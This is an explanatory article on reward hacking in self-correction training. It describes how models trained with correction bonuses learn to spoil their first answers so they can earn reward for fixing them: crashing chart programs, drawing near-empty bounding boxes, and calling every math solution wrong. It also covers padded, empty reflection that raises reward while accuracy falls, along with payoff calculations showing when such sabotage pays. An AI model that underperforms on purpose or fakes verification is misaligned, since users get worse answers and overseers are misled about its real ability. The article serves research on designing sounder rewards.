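# Manufactured errors: how models game rewards for reflection and self-correction

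## Why models are paid to catch and fix their own mistakes

Language models often get a question wrong and then get it right when someone asks them to look again. Developers want models to correct themselves reliably, so some training schemes reward them for noticing and fixing their own errors. The reward is a number, and training makes high-reward behavior more likely. This becomes a problem when a model can get a high reward without improving its answers.

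In *MM-ReCoder*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to look at a picture of a chart and write code that redraws it. The model wrote a program, saw the resulting image, and wrote a second program. Its reward was the quality of the second program, plus a bonus of 0.1 whenever the second scored higher than the first. The model learned to write "extremely poor first-turn outputs". Only 64.5% of its first programs ran at all, against 91.8% in a run without the bonus, while the second programs scored about the same in both runs (84.3 and 83.9 out of 100). The model improved 87.5% of its charts between attempts with the bonus and 3.4% without it, but almost all of the extra improvement came from fixing errors the model had introduced itself.

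A manufactured error is a mistake that training has taught a model to make because fixing it earns reward. The model doesn't need to plan this, although Tang and colleagues call the behaviour intentional. Outputs that started badly and finished well scored higher than the rest, so training made them more common.

### Rewards from an answer key

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a rule for choosing what to write next. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the policy writes an answer and a program scores it by comparing it with an answer key or running code against tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of how such programs err, credits the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model presented in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

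DeepSeek-R1 used an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), and so do many of the systems that follow. For each question the policy samples a group of $G$ outputs, the checker gives each a reward $r_i$, and GRPO turns the rewards into relative scores called advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread. Suppose the policy tries a question four times and one attempt is right. The right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the right attempt more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. Older methods trained a second network, the critic, to estimate how well the policy should be doing.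 *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that GRPO replaces the critic with the group's average reward.

Plain GRPO also gives every token (word or piece of a word) in an output the same advantage, which *Step Potential Advantage Estimation* (2026) describes as coarse credit assignment. If an output contains a bad first answer followed by a good repair, and the output as a whole scores above the group's average, training makes both the bad answer and the repair more likely.

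GRPO will amplify any behavior that earns reward, even if the designer didn't intend it. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which researchers rigged the checker to accept wrong answers that contained the trigger "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker. The model did not exploit a different trigger that worked only half the time, so a loophole has to yield enough reward, often enough, before a policy adopts it.

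An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward also grades what comes before it, often with a learned scorer. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews these scorers. An answer key can sometimes replace the learned scorer, as in *S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which trained small models to alternate between solving a problem and verifying the solution. In the outcome version, an output earned +1 if its last solution was correct and −1 if not. In the process version, every solution earned +1 or −1 for its own correctness, and every check earned +1 only if its verdict agreed with the answer key. The process version improved the accuracy of the intermediate steps more, but the outcome version gave stronger base models more consistent gains. Ma and colleagues attribute those gains to the models' greater freedom to find their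 own way to the answer.

### Two attempts, or one long trace

Self-correction training comes in two main forms. In two-attempt training, the model gives a first answer, re-examines it, and then gives a revision. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) set out the standard version and introduced a method called SCoRe. The model solves a mathematics problem, then is told that the solution might contain an error and asked to correct any error. It gets the same instruction whether its first answer was right or wrong, and it gets no other help. Tang and colleagues' chart model had more help, since it could see what its first program drew.

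The other form happens inside a single reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. A model may doubt a step, go back and change course several times before submitting anything. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confident First, Reflective Second* that when the first answer is explicit, both it and the revision can be graded against the answer key, so nobody has to annotate the reasoning to find out whether the revision helped. A free-flowing trace has no committed first answer, so a researcher must decide what the model would have answered before a change of mind to know whether the change repaired anything. S²R falls in between, because its traces consist of marked solutions and checks. If a check returns "incorrect", the model writes a new solution, and if it returns "correct", the trace ends.

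### The four outcomes of a revision

Grading both answers gives four possible outcomes. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted how often each occurred in 29 open-weight models, without further training for self-correction. The right-hand column below gives the counts for one of them, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the 1,319 school-level word problems in the GSM8K test.

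| First answer | Revision | Name | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | kept right | 186 |
| wrong | right | fix | 381 |
| right | wrong | break | 44 |
| wrong | wrong | still wrong | 708 |

First-answer accuracy is the share of questions the model got right before revising, here 230 of 1,319, or 17.4%. Final accuracy is the share it got right after revising, 567 of 1,319, or 43.0%. Reflection gain is final accuracy minus first-answer accuracy, about 25.5 points. The repair rate is the share of wrong first answers that the model fixed, 381 of 1,089, or 35.0%. The break rate is the share of right first answers that it changed to wrong ones, which was 44 of 230, or 19.1%, despite the large gain.

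These measures fit together. Write $a$ for first-answer accuracy, $\rho$ for the repair rate and $\delta$ for the break rate. Then

$$\text{reflection gain} = (1-a)\,\rho - a\,\delta$$

Revision can fix only answers that were wrong and break only those that were right, so the same repair and break rates that help a weak model can hurt a strong one. Revision improves accuracy only when first-answer accuracy $a$ is below $\rho/(\rho+\delta)$, where $\rho$ is the repair rate and $\delta$ is the break rate. With Llama's rates, the break-even point is about 65%. A model that already gets 90% right has few errors to fix and many right answers to lose, so even a low break rate can cancel out a much higher repair rate.

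Reflection gain alone is a poor measure of progress. Lin and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about videos, look at the footage again, and confirm or revise its answer. Rewarding the final answer and adding a correction bonus raised the reflection gain on the Video-MME benchmark from −0.3 to +0.5 points, while first-answer accuracy went from 60.4% to 60.3%. Their own method, which protects the first answer, produced a smaller gain of +0.3 points but a final accuracy of 64.5%, compared with 60.8% for the model trained with the correction bonus. Ranking the two models by reflection gain would put the worse one first. Lin and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so differences of a few tenths of a point are weak evidence, but the 3.7-point gap in final accuracy is much larger.

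The number of corrections a model makes is also a poor measure of how well it self-corrects. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) compares several training methods and finds that some with high self-correction rates end up with lower accuracy. This suggests that training had pushed the models to make corrections whether or not there was an error to fix.

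### Why a reward for the final answer was not enough

Models need extra reward for revising their answers only if their revisions don't help by default, and in 2024 they did not. Kumar and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to revise its answers to problems from MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics questions, and its accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%. Across all problems, it corrected 4.6% and turned 15.8% from right to wrong. This means it fixed about 10% of its wrong answers and broke 30% of its right ones. At those rates, revising would raise accuracy only for a model that initially got fewer than about a quarter of the questions right.

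Newer models do better, though unevenly. In Zhang's study, always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 model settings on BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions), 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal inference. In *SIRIS* (2026), recent frontier models judge whether a research recommendation still stands when the simulator behind it contains errors, then review their choices. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, a net gain of two.

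Before turning to reinforcement learning, Kumar and colleagues tried imitation. They collected two-attempt transcripts, kept those in which the model had corrected a wrong answer, and trained the model to reproduce them. The model learned to change its answers but not when to change them, and its accuracy fell from 55.4% on the first attempt to 41.2% on the second. Training on a second dataset, which paired wrong answers with correct ones to make artificial corrections, produced a gain of 1.8 points between attempts. When the researchers added examples in which both answers were correct, to discourage needless changes, the model trained on the second dataset scored 55.0% on both attempts, without correcting any wrong answers or spoiling any right ones.

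The imitation data had another weakness. The model trained on artificial repairs got better at correcting a fixed collection of old mistakes but worse at correcting the ones it now made itself. Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the policy trains on its own current answers. Kumar and colleagues therefore ran ordinary two-attempt reinforcement learning, with a reward for a correct second answer. Accuracy rose on both attempts, but the gap between them did not grow. The model increasingly repeated its first answer instead of revising it, a failure called behaviour collapse.

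Kumar and colleagues explain this by pointing out that two strategies can earn full reward on the training problems, and that a large network can learn either. The policy can improve its answer from one attempt to the next, or it can give its best answer first and leave it unchanged. Only real correction carries over to new problems, where some first answers will again be wrong, but a reward for the final answer does not favor real correction over the other strategy.

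Tang and colleagues' chart experiments suggest that rewards may favor copying a first answer over revising it even more strongly. In their run without a bonus, the model repeated its first program in 46.9% of cases. Before reinforcement learning, its revisions made working charts slightly worse on average, so once a first program ran, copying it had a higher expected reward than changing it. Training can therefore lead a model that starts out bad at revising to stop doing it, which leaves the model without practice.

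*PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in a different model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The share of answers that changed on the second attempt dropped sharply during ordinary two-attempt training. The collapse was partial, since the model still improved from 62.1% on the first attempt to 64.0% on the second.

A reward for final correctness treats an answer that was right throughout the same as one that started wrong and ended right. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) observe in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* that it even gives the same reward when a model discards a correct answer and later recovers it. The correction bonus was meant to break this tie by rewarding a fix more than a right answer left alone, so that models would have a reason to correct their first answer rather than repeat it. Kumar and colleagues added a bonus of this kind, with a matching penalty for changing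 a correct answer to a wrong one. But the bonus also rewards a model for having been wrong first. Whether a policy gains by making its first answer wrong depends on the size of the bonus, what else the reward counts, and how reliably the policy can correct the error.

### Three ways to collect the reward without answering better

A model that manufactures an error exploits the comparison between its first answer and its revision. This works even if the answer key is perfect and every grade is correct, because the first answer was wrong and the revision is better. The exploit also takes no skill to find, since any model can write a wrong answer.

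Rewards for verification encourage a different behavior, the empty check, which is text that looks like verification but cannot change or test the answer. Jiang and colleagues produced an extreme example when they let rewards from later turns count towards the model's verdict on its first answer. A verdict of "wrong" triggered another attempt, which could earn reward. The model ended up calling every answer wrong, including the correct ones, so its verdicts carried no information.

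A model can also pad its reasoning with doubts, second thoughts and promises to reconsider that it never follows up on. This can raise its reward when signs of reflection earn points separately from correctness. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a run whose reward added points for desired behaviours to points for correct answers. At step 1,302, the total reward was still rising while accuracy was falling.

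## When a manufactured error earns more than a correct first answer

A correction bonus depends on the gap between the scores of the first and revised answers. A policy can widen that gap by improving its revision or by worsening its first answer, and simple arithmetic shows when the latter increases the total reward.

### What each outcome earns

Let $r_1$ be 1 if the first answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $r_2$ be the same for the revision. An outcome reward is $r_2$. A pure improvement reward is $r_2 - r_1$. Kumar and colleagues' objective for SCoRe is $r_1 + r_2 + \alpha(r_2 - r_1)$, which rewards the correctness of both answers and adds a bonus for improvement, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus.

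| First answer → revision | Outcome reward | Improvement reward | Summed reward | Summed reward, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right → right (kept right) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| wrong → right (fix) | 1 | 1 | 1 + α | 11 |
| right → wrong (break) | 0 | −1 | 1 − α | −9 |
| wrong → wrong (still wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the outcome reward, correcting a wrong first answer earns the same as keeping a right one. Under the improvement reward, a policy that is right both times earns nothing, the same as one that is wrong both times. Under the summed reward, correcting a wrong answer earns more than keeping a right one when $\alpha$ is above 1. Kumar and colleagues recommend a value above 1 and used 10.

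The large bonus is meant to stop behaviour collapse. But if a single total reward reinforces both answers, the bonus can do this only by making fixing a mistake earn more than keeping a correct first answer. Manufacturing an error and then fixing it also earns more, because the total is the same whether or not the first mistake was genuine.

More generally, suppose a correct first answer earns $w$, and fixing a wrong answer earns $b$ more at the revision stage than keeping a correct one. A policy that makes an error and then fixes it gains $b$ and gives up $w$, so it earns more than a policy that starts with the correct answer when $b > w$. Lin and colleagues trained a comparison baseline that rewarded the final answer and added a correction bonus. It gave no reward for the first answer, so $w = 0$ and any bonus favors making an error and fixing it.

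Some published rewards pass this test. *SRPO* (2025), which trains models that reason about images, gives 0.5 for a right first answer, then 0.25 for keeping it or 0.5 for fixing a wrong one. Leaving aside its rewards for format and length, a right answer that the model keeps earns 0.75 and a fix earns 0.5. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Han, Di and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result without rewarding the first answer in the stage that trains revision. It penalizes every revision, even a successful one, so a right answer left alone earns 1.0 and a fix earns 0.9, a small margin in the right direction.

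Abbasloo and Cheng have a model argue against its first answer before it gives a final one. They normally give a reward of 1 for a correct first answer and 1 for a correct final answer, but they double the final reward when the first answer was wrong and the argument against it also reached a wrong answer. A model that then corrects itself gets a total of 2, the same as a model that starts with the correct answer and keeps it despite a wrong challenge.

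### The value of a correct first answer

The table covers single outcomes, but a policy in training faces probabilities. Lin and colleagues work out what first-answer accuracy is worth on average. The average improvement reward is simply the reflection gain, $(1-a)\rho - a\delta$, where $a$ is first-answer accuracy, $\rho$ the repair rate and $\delta$ the break rate. Collecting the terms in $a$ gives

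$$\text{improvement} = \rho - (\rho + \delta)\,a$$

and adding $a$ gives

$$\text{final accuracy} = \rho + (1 - \rho - \delta)\,a$$

The coefficient of $a$ in each line is the value of a correct first answer, meaning how much more reward the policy can expect when its first answer is right rather than wrong. With a repair rate of 0.6 and a break rate of 0.1, the final answer is right 90% of the time after a right first answer and 60% of the time after a wrong one. A correct first answer is therefore worth 0.3 under the outcome reward. Under the improvement reward, a right first answer earns −0.1 on average and a wrong one earns 0.6, so a correct first answer is worth −0.7.

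The outcome reward reduces the value of a correct first answer, and reduces it more as the model gets better at repairs. But the value stays positive as long as $\rho + \delta$ is below 1, so the policy has little incentive to get the first answer right, but no incentive to get it wrong. The improvement reward makes the value negative whenever revisions sometimes change a wrong answer to a right one or a right answer to a wrong one.

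A correct first answer is worth less with each added round of revision. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, independently derived the same formula for final accuracy and applied it repeatedly. If the repair and break rates are the same in every round, a correct first answer is worth $(1-\rho-\delta)^t$ after $t$ rounds. At the rates above, that is 0.3 after one round, 0.09 after two and 0.027 after three. The predicted accuracies closely matched measurements over five rounds of revision with eight models. When the researchers set the starting accuracy to different values, the final accuracy settled at the same level each time. So if only the last of many answers is rewarded, getting the first one right adds almost nothing to a policy's expected reward.

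Lin and colleagues assume fixed repair and break rates, but these may change as a model improves. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested three older models on 500 school-level word problems. DeepSeek-Chat, which got 94% right, repaired 5 of its 30 errors, or 17%. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, which got 66% and 70% right, repaired 27% and 29% of theirs. The strongest model made only 30 errors, so the difference could be due to chance. Li's explanation is that stronger models no longer make shallow errors, such as arithmetic slips, so the errors that remain are deeper.

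If Li is right, the average repair rate makes the outcome reward look better than it is, because the errors a model is closest to eliminating are also the ones it repairs most easily. For example, a model might repair an arithmetic slip 90% of the time and break a right answer to the same question 10% of the time. Getting the sum right the first time is then worth $1 - 0.9 - 0.1 = 0$, so the outcome reward gives the policy no incentive to stop making the slip.

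### Working out the break-even bonus

The same method applies to the summed reward. A correct first answer earns 1 directly, adds $1-\rho-\delta$ through the final answer, and loses $\alpha(\rho+\delta)$ through the bonus. Its value is therefore

$$2 - (1+\alpha)(\rho+\delta)$$

This falls to zero when $\alpha = 2/(\rho+\delta) - 1$, so the largest safe bonus depends on how often the model's revisions change a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. The table below applies the formula to the example rates and to rates computed from accuracies published by Kumar and colleagues, who did not make this calculation themselves. HumanEval is a test of writing short programs.

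| Rates | Repair rate | Break rate | Value of a correct first answer, α = 10 | Break-even α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 60% | 10% | −5.7 | 1.9 |
| MATH, before training | 9.7% | 30.0% | −2.4 | 4.0 |
| MATH, after SCoRe | 14.5% | 2.3% | +0.15 | 10.9 |
| HumanEval, after SCoRe | 31.9% | 5.7% | −2.1 | 4.3 |

At the trained model's rates on MATH, a correct first answer is worth slightly more than a wrong one. The model got 200 of the 500 test problems wrong at first and then fixed 29 of them. If it had fixed 32, a correct first answer would have been worth less than a wrong one. On HumanEval, where the model was much better at fixing wrong answers, the same bonus makes a correct first answer worth about 2.1 less than a wrong one.

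The row for the untrained model shows that breaks matter too. That model repaired fewer than one in ten of its errors, so wrong first answers seldom led to a large reward. But it also ruined 30% of its right answers, and each break loses 9 points when $\alpha$ is 10. A right first answer therefore earned −1.3 on average, while a wrong one earned +1.1. A policy that revises carelessly can gain by being wrong first because it then has no right answer to break.

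### Why planted errors are easier to repair

These averages understate the danger, because they come from honest mistakes. A model makes honest mistakes mostly on hard questions, but it can plant an error on an easy one. With $\alpha = 10$, a planted error earns 11 if the repair succeeds and nothing if it fails, while a correct first answer that the model keeps earns 2. Planting the error therefore earns more on average if the repair succeeds more than 2 times in 11, or about 18% of the time. SCoRe's model repaired 14.5% of its honest errors on MATH, just below that threshold. A model should easily exceed 18% on questions it could have answered correctly the first time.

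Honest repair also takes more skill than fixing a manufactured error. Li divides it into detecting that an answer is wrong, locating the error and correcting it, and a model can succeed at one part but fail at another. GPT-3.5 Turbo recognized 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong but corrected only 27%. A policy that always gets its first answer wrong doesn't need to detect or locate the error. It can ignore the first attempt and solve the problem properly on the second.

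Suppose such a policy answered every MATH problem wrongly at first, then got 60.0% right on the second attempt, matching the first-attempt accuracy of SCoRe's model. Under the summed reward with $\alpha = 10$, it would earn $0.6 \times 11 = 6.6$ per problem on average. SCoRe's model, which scores 60.0% on the first attempt and 64.4% on the second, would earn $0.600 + 0.644 + 10 \times 0.044$, or about 1.7. The policy with planted errors would earn almost four times as much reward while getting fewer final answers right.

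In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), Wu, Kapur and colleagues show how much planted errors can differ from real ones. They trained three small models on worked solutions to four-digit multiplications and 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. They inserted errors into one solution in five, and followed each error with an admission of the mistake and the correct step. They then gave each model partial solutions that stopped right after an error, and checked whether it noticed and corrected the error. Some of these errors were artificial, and others were real mistakes by a version of the same model trained only on error-free solutions.

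On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognized 94% of the artificial errors and 8% of the real ones. On multiplication, Gemma 3 recognized 83% of the artificial errors and 20% of the real ones. Qwen2.5 recognized 78% of the real multiplication errors but corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of the artificial ones. In a quarter of the cases where it failed, it repeated the mistake. The researchers' error generator could reproduce at least 95% of the real multiplication errors exactly, so the artificial errors did not look unusual. They differed from the real ones in where they occurred, because a model's real mistakes come at the steps it tends to get wrong.

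The researchers planted these errors, and the models had practiced on errors of the same kind. A policy that manufactures its own errors during reinforcement learning would get similar practice, because it would keep repairing them. If it repaired them as reliably as Qwen2.5 repaired artificial multiplication errors, each error would earn about 10.9 under the summed reward, compared with 2 for keeping a correct first answer.

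However, models do not always repair planted errors. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put identical errors, some as simple as 1 + 1 = 3, in either the user's message or the model's own reply, and let the model continue. On average, fourteen open models without special training in reasoning corrected errors in their own replies 64.5% less often than the same errors in the user's message. A model that could not repair such errors would gain nothing by planting them.

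But when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, the gap shrank by 89.3%, and fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrections shrank it by 76.0%. In two-attempt training, the instruction to look for an error probably has a similar effect. Tsui also collected real errors that models had left uncorrected and showed them to the same models as if a user had written them. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, which again suggests that real errors are much harder to correct than planted ones.

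### The bonus must reinforce the first answer

The calculations so far assume that a single total reward reinforces both answers. Kumar and colleagues wrote their objective as a sum, but in training they credited each attempt only with its own immediate reward. The bonus belonged to the second attempt, so the first answer earned credit only for being correct. The value of −2.1 for HumanEval therefore describes the incentive that the same bonus would have created if it had reinforced the whole output.

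The results fit this account. First-answer accuracy on MATH was 60.0% both with and without the bonus, even though $\alpha$ was ten times the threshold in the payoff table. Second-answer accuracy was 64.4% with the bonus and 62.6% without it.

In many other training setups, later rewards do count towards earlier tokens, scaled by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The first answer's tokens then receive $1+\gamma$ when the model keeps a right answer and $\gamma(1+\alpha)$ when it fixes a wrong one. The fix earns more when $\gamma\alpha > 1$, so the bonus $\alpha$ must exceed $1/\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0$, as in SCoRe, no bonus is large enough. At $\gamma = 1$, the threshold is 1, as in the table. Kumar and colleagues also tried $\gamma = 0.8$ with $\alpha = 1$, where $\alpha$ is below the threshold of 1.25. The model collapsed into repeating its first answers rather than learning to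 spoil them.

Plain GRPO applies the reward for a correction to the first answer as well, because every token in an output shares one advantage. Suppose a policy answers a question four times under the summed reward with $\alpha = 10$. Three outputs are right throughout and earn 2 each, and one contains an error that the model then corrects, which earns 11. The corrected output gets an advantage of about +1.7, and each of the others gets about −0.6. Training then makes the wrong first answer more likely and the three right ones less likely.

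A smaller bonus would not weaken the effect in this group. With $\alpha = 1.1$, the repaired output would earn 2.1 instead of 11, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the advantages would be the same. When every output in a group ends with a right answer, any bonus above the threshold has the same effect. In groups where some outputs end with a wrong answer, the spread of rewards is wider and a small bonus has less influence. Lin and colleagues did not divide by the standard deviation, so a small bonus had only a small effect in their baseline.

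### Training must stumble on the behaviour

An incentive has no effect until the policy produces an output that benefits from it. *SRPO* notes that reinforcement learning usually steers a model towards high-reward reasoning it can already produce, rather than creating new abilities. A model needs no new ability to manufacture errors, because training samples outputs at random and even an easy question sometimes gets a wrong first answer. A slip that occurs in 1% of outputs will appear in about 8% of groups of eight, the group size that Lin, Han, Tang and their colleagues all used. If the model repairs the slip and the reward is above the threshold, GRPO makes the whole sequence more common.

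A model can learn to manufacture errors without ever intending to. At first, the errors are ordinary slips, and outputs that contain them receive higher rewards. As the errors become more common, the model gets more practice at repairing them, which should raise the reward for these outputs further.

Training often limits how far a policy can drift from its starting point, but this may do little to stop the exploit. Kumar and colleagues subtract from the reward 0.01 times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of a reference model. Suppose the reference model gets a question wrong once in a hundred attempts. A policy could switch to getting it wrong every time with a divergence as low as $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. The penalty would then be less than 0.05, while a bonus of $\alpha = 10$ that reinforced the first answer could raise the reward by up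 to 9.

Behaviour collapse is a more serious obstacle. A policy that always copies its first answer never repairs an error, so it never receives the reward for doing so. The behaviour a policy ends up with may depend on what it happens to learn first.

Tang and colleagues' chart model shows that a policy doesn't always use an exploit that would raise its reward. When only the second program's score counted, a bonus of 0.1 for any improvement ruined the first programs. In another run, they added half the first program's score to the reward. The model could still have gained by making its first program worse by less than 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale, provided the second was as good as before. Instead, it repeated its first program in 55.6% of cases and improved it in only 2.2%.

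## Training runs in which models spoiled their first answer

The best-documented manufactured errors come from the chart experiments by Tang and colleagues. They trained a model under seven versions of the same reward and published the scores of both its programs for each version. A study of finding object parts in images reports a similar collapse of first answers. The evidence from mathematics, code and agents is much thinner.

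### Chart code

Tang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that reads images and text. They trained it to imitate 160,000 pairs of charts and programs, then 7,000 two-attempt examples in which a larger model's second program was better than its first. During reinforcement learning, GRPO gave the first and second programs in each response the same advantage, so the bonus reinforced both.

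A rule-based grader compared each redrawn chart with the original on chart type, layout, text and colour, and averaged the results into a score from 0 to 1. The reward for a pair of programs was the second program's score, plus a weight times the first program's score, plus a fixed bonus if the second scored higher, however small the improvement. The table gives the results on ChartMimic, a chart-drawing benchmark, with scores out of 100.

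| Weight on first score | Bonus | First programs that ran | First score | Final score | Improved | Repeated first program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 91.8% | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4% | 46.9% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 64.5% | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5% | 0.3% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 79.0% | 73.7 | 83.2 | 77.1% | 0.0% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 71.8% | 72.5 | 77.7 | 77.7% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 96.5% | 85.0 | 85.5 | 2.2% | 55.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 95.2% | 83.7 | 84.9 | 3.2% | 45.9% |
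| 1 | 0.1 | 95.5% | 84.7 | 84.2 | 1.4% | 5.1% |

With a bonus of 0.1 and no weight on the first score, first programs scored 15.1 points lower than in the run without a bonus, and final programs scored 0.4 points higher. A bonus that taught the model to revise better should have raised the final score noticeably, while training that simply damaged the model should have lowered both scores.

The bonus made the model's first programs worse than they had been before reinforcement learning, when they scored 75.2. In the three runs that added a bonus and did not count the first score, that score fell to 66.7, 73.7 and 72.5. The drop can't be explained by the model neglecting its first program because only the second one counted. Neglect would have left the score near 75.2, and in the run that also did not count the first score but had no bonus, it rose to 81.8.

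The "improved" column seems to count only charts for which both programs ran. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer open model that Tang and colleagues tested without training it, the improved share was 6.0%, although the share of programs that ran rose by 10.7 percentage points between attempts. If the column included those repairs, its figure would be at least 10.7%. If it does exclude them, the trained model spoiled its first programs in two ways. About a third crashed, and most of the rest drew a worse chart than the second program did.

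Where both programs ran, the second scored 10.1 points higher on average, so a typical first chart was clearly worse than the second but still recognizable. Tang and colleagues call these first programs "extremely poor", which is too strong for many of them. The gap was still wider than the bonus required, since any improvement earned the full amount. One plausible reason is that the model's outputs vary from sample to sample, so a second program is more likely to beat a bad first program than a slightly weakened one, and nothing in the reward discouraged a wide gap.

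Although small, the bonus was a large part of what the model gained. It added roughly 0.09 per chart, since about nine charts in ten improved between attempts, while the final charts were only 0.004 better than in the run without a bonus. In a separate experiment on mixing different graders, Tang and colleagues found that the exact weights made little difference and that even a small weight gave the model enough signal to learn.

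Larger bonuses did not spoil the first programs further, but the largest, 0.5, lowered the final score by 6.2 points compared with the run without a bonus. With that bonus, a second program could earn half a point just by beating a bad first program, so its own quality mattered relatively less. Tang and colleagues report one result per setting, so the smaller differences between bonuses may be due to chance.

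Rewarding the first program's score as well stopped the exploit at all three weights tested. But the model went back to leaving its first program alone, and almost no real correction remained. Where both programs ran, the average change from the first to the second was −0.03, 0.01 and 0.00 points. Correction had already been small in the run with neither a bonus nor a first-program reward, which averaged a gain of only 0.21 points.

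At a weight of 1, the model repeated its first program in only 5.1% of cases, but only 1.4% of charts improved and 1.4% got worse. The model apparently rewrote most programs without changing their scores. That row differs sharply from the two above it and may be a quirk of one run. If it is accurate, a low repetition rate doesn't show that a model is correcting its errors. The model revised more usefully when Tang and colleagues held the first program fixed and trained only the second.

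### Boxes around parts of objects

Mehrab, Alomari and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL-Instruct-4B to find a named part of an object, such as the handle of a mug. The model first locates the whole object and draws a box around the part. It then criticizes that box, states whether it needs adjusting, and gives a final box. The main measure is the area that the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect box scores 1 and a box that misses the part entirely scores 0.

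The training reward includes a bonus for improving on the first box. Normally, the improvement counts only if the final box also beats one drawn by SAM3, a separate image model. Mehrab and colleagues trained one version without this comparison, so any gain over the model's own first box earned the bonus. The first box's overlap with the true box rose at first, then collapsed towards zero. They conclude that the model had learned to draw bad first boxes to leave more room for improvement. With the SAM3 comparison in place, the first boxes stayed good throughout training.

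The model had learned to draw better first boxes before they began to deteriorate, so the collapse was not a failure to learn the task. But the evidence is a training curve from one altered run, without a table of scores like the one for the charts.

It is also unclear whether the first box still earned its own reward in that run. The full method rewards each box separately for its overlap. In describing the altered run, Mehrab and colleagues mention removing only the outside comparison. But they introduce the experiment as a test of whether "the initial IoU reward" (IoU, or intersection over union, is the overlap measure) is also necessary, so they may have removed both.

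The difference matters because the two versions create different incentives. Let $R_1$ be the reward for the first box's overlap and $R_2$ the reward for the final box's. If the first box still earned its own reward, the total for overlap was

$$R_1 + R_2 + (R_2 - R_1) = 2R_2$$

The first box's score cancels out of the total reward, even when the final box is worse, because the method then subtracts the difference as a penalty. A bad first box would not have changed the total, just as a manufactured error doesn't change the summed reward when $\alpha = 1$. The method also rewards accurate coordinates and a well-placed point, and the first answer's scores for these cancel too if the final answer is at least as good.

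If the first box no longer earned its own reward, an improving pair of boxes earned

$$R_2 + (R_2 - R_1) = 2R_2 - R_1$$

Any overlap in the first box then reduced the total, so the best first box missed the part completely. This version makes a collapse to nearly zero much easier to explain. Under the other, first boxes might have drifted, but a good first box should still have helped the model draw a good final one. The published description doesn't make clear which version they trained. If they removed both protections, the experiment can't show that the outside comparison alone prevents the exploit.

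As with the charts, a model whose first answers were protected gradually stopped correcting them. Early in training it often revised its boxes, and the revisions helped on balance. By the end it consistently left them unchanged. Mehrab and colleagues think this happened naturally as the first boxes improved and left less to fix.

### What "intentionally" can mean

Tang and colleagues write that their model produced poor first programs "intentionally", and Mehrab and colleagues call their model's first boxes "deliberately" poor. Both groups infer this intent from scores. Their evidence supports the claim that the bad answers appeared because they earned reward. In the chart experiments, the first programs got worse in every run where the reward included a bonus and did not count the first program's score, and in no other run.

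"Intentionally" could also mean that the model was able to give a better first answer but gave a worse one. The good final programs are only partial evidence for this, because the model wrote them after seeing either the chart its first program drew or an error message. The same model wrote better first programs before reinforcement learning began, which is stronger evidence, but it may have lost that skill over many training steps spent doing something else.

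The models may have learned the exploit without working out that a failure now would be rewarded later. Both write out some reasoning before they answer, but neither paper presents an example in which the model plans to do badly, and the exploit doesn't require such planning.

Asking the spoiled model for a single answer, with no revision to follow, could separate some of these possibilities. A good answer would mean that the model had kept its ability and learned to give worse answers only when a second attempt would follow. If the answer was bad, the habit would have spread to ordinary use, where people may see only one answer. Mehrab and colleagues ran this test on their protected model, which scored 75.40 out of 100 with a plain single-answer prompt and 75.56 with the full procedure. They don't report the same test for the model whose first boxes collapsed.

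### Mathematics, code and agents

The closest case in text comes from Jiang and colleagues. Their model solves a mathematics problem, judges its own solution, and revises only if the verdict is "wrong". Normally the solution, the verdict and the revision each earn a reward for being correct. In one variant, the first solution earned no reward of its own, but the reward for an accurate verdict also reinforced that solution. The model came to call almost every first solution wrong, while its final accuracy rose as usual.

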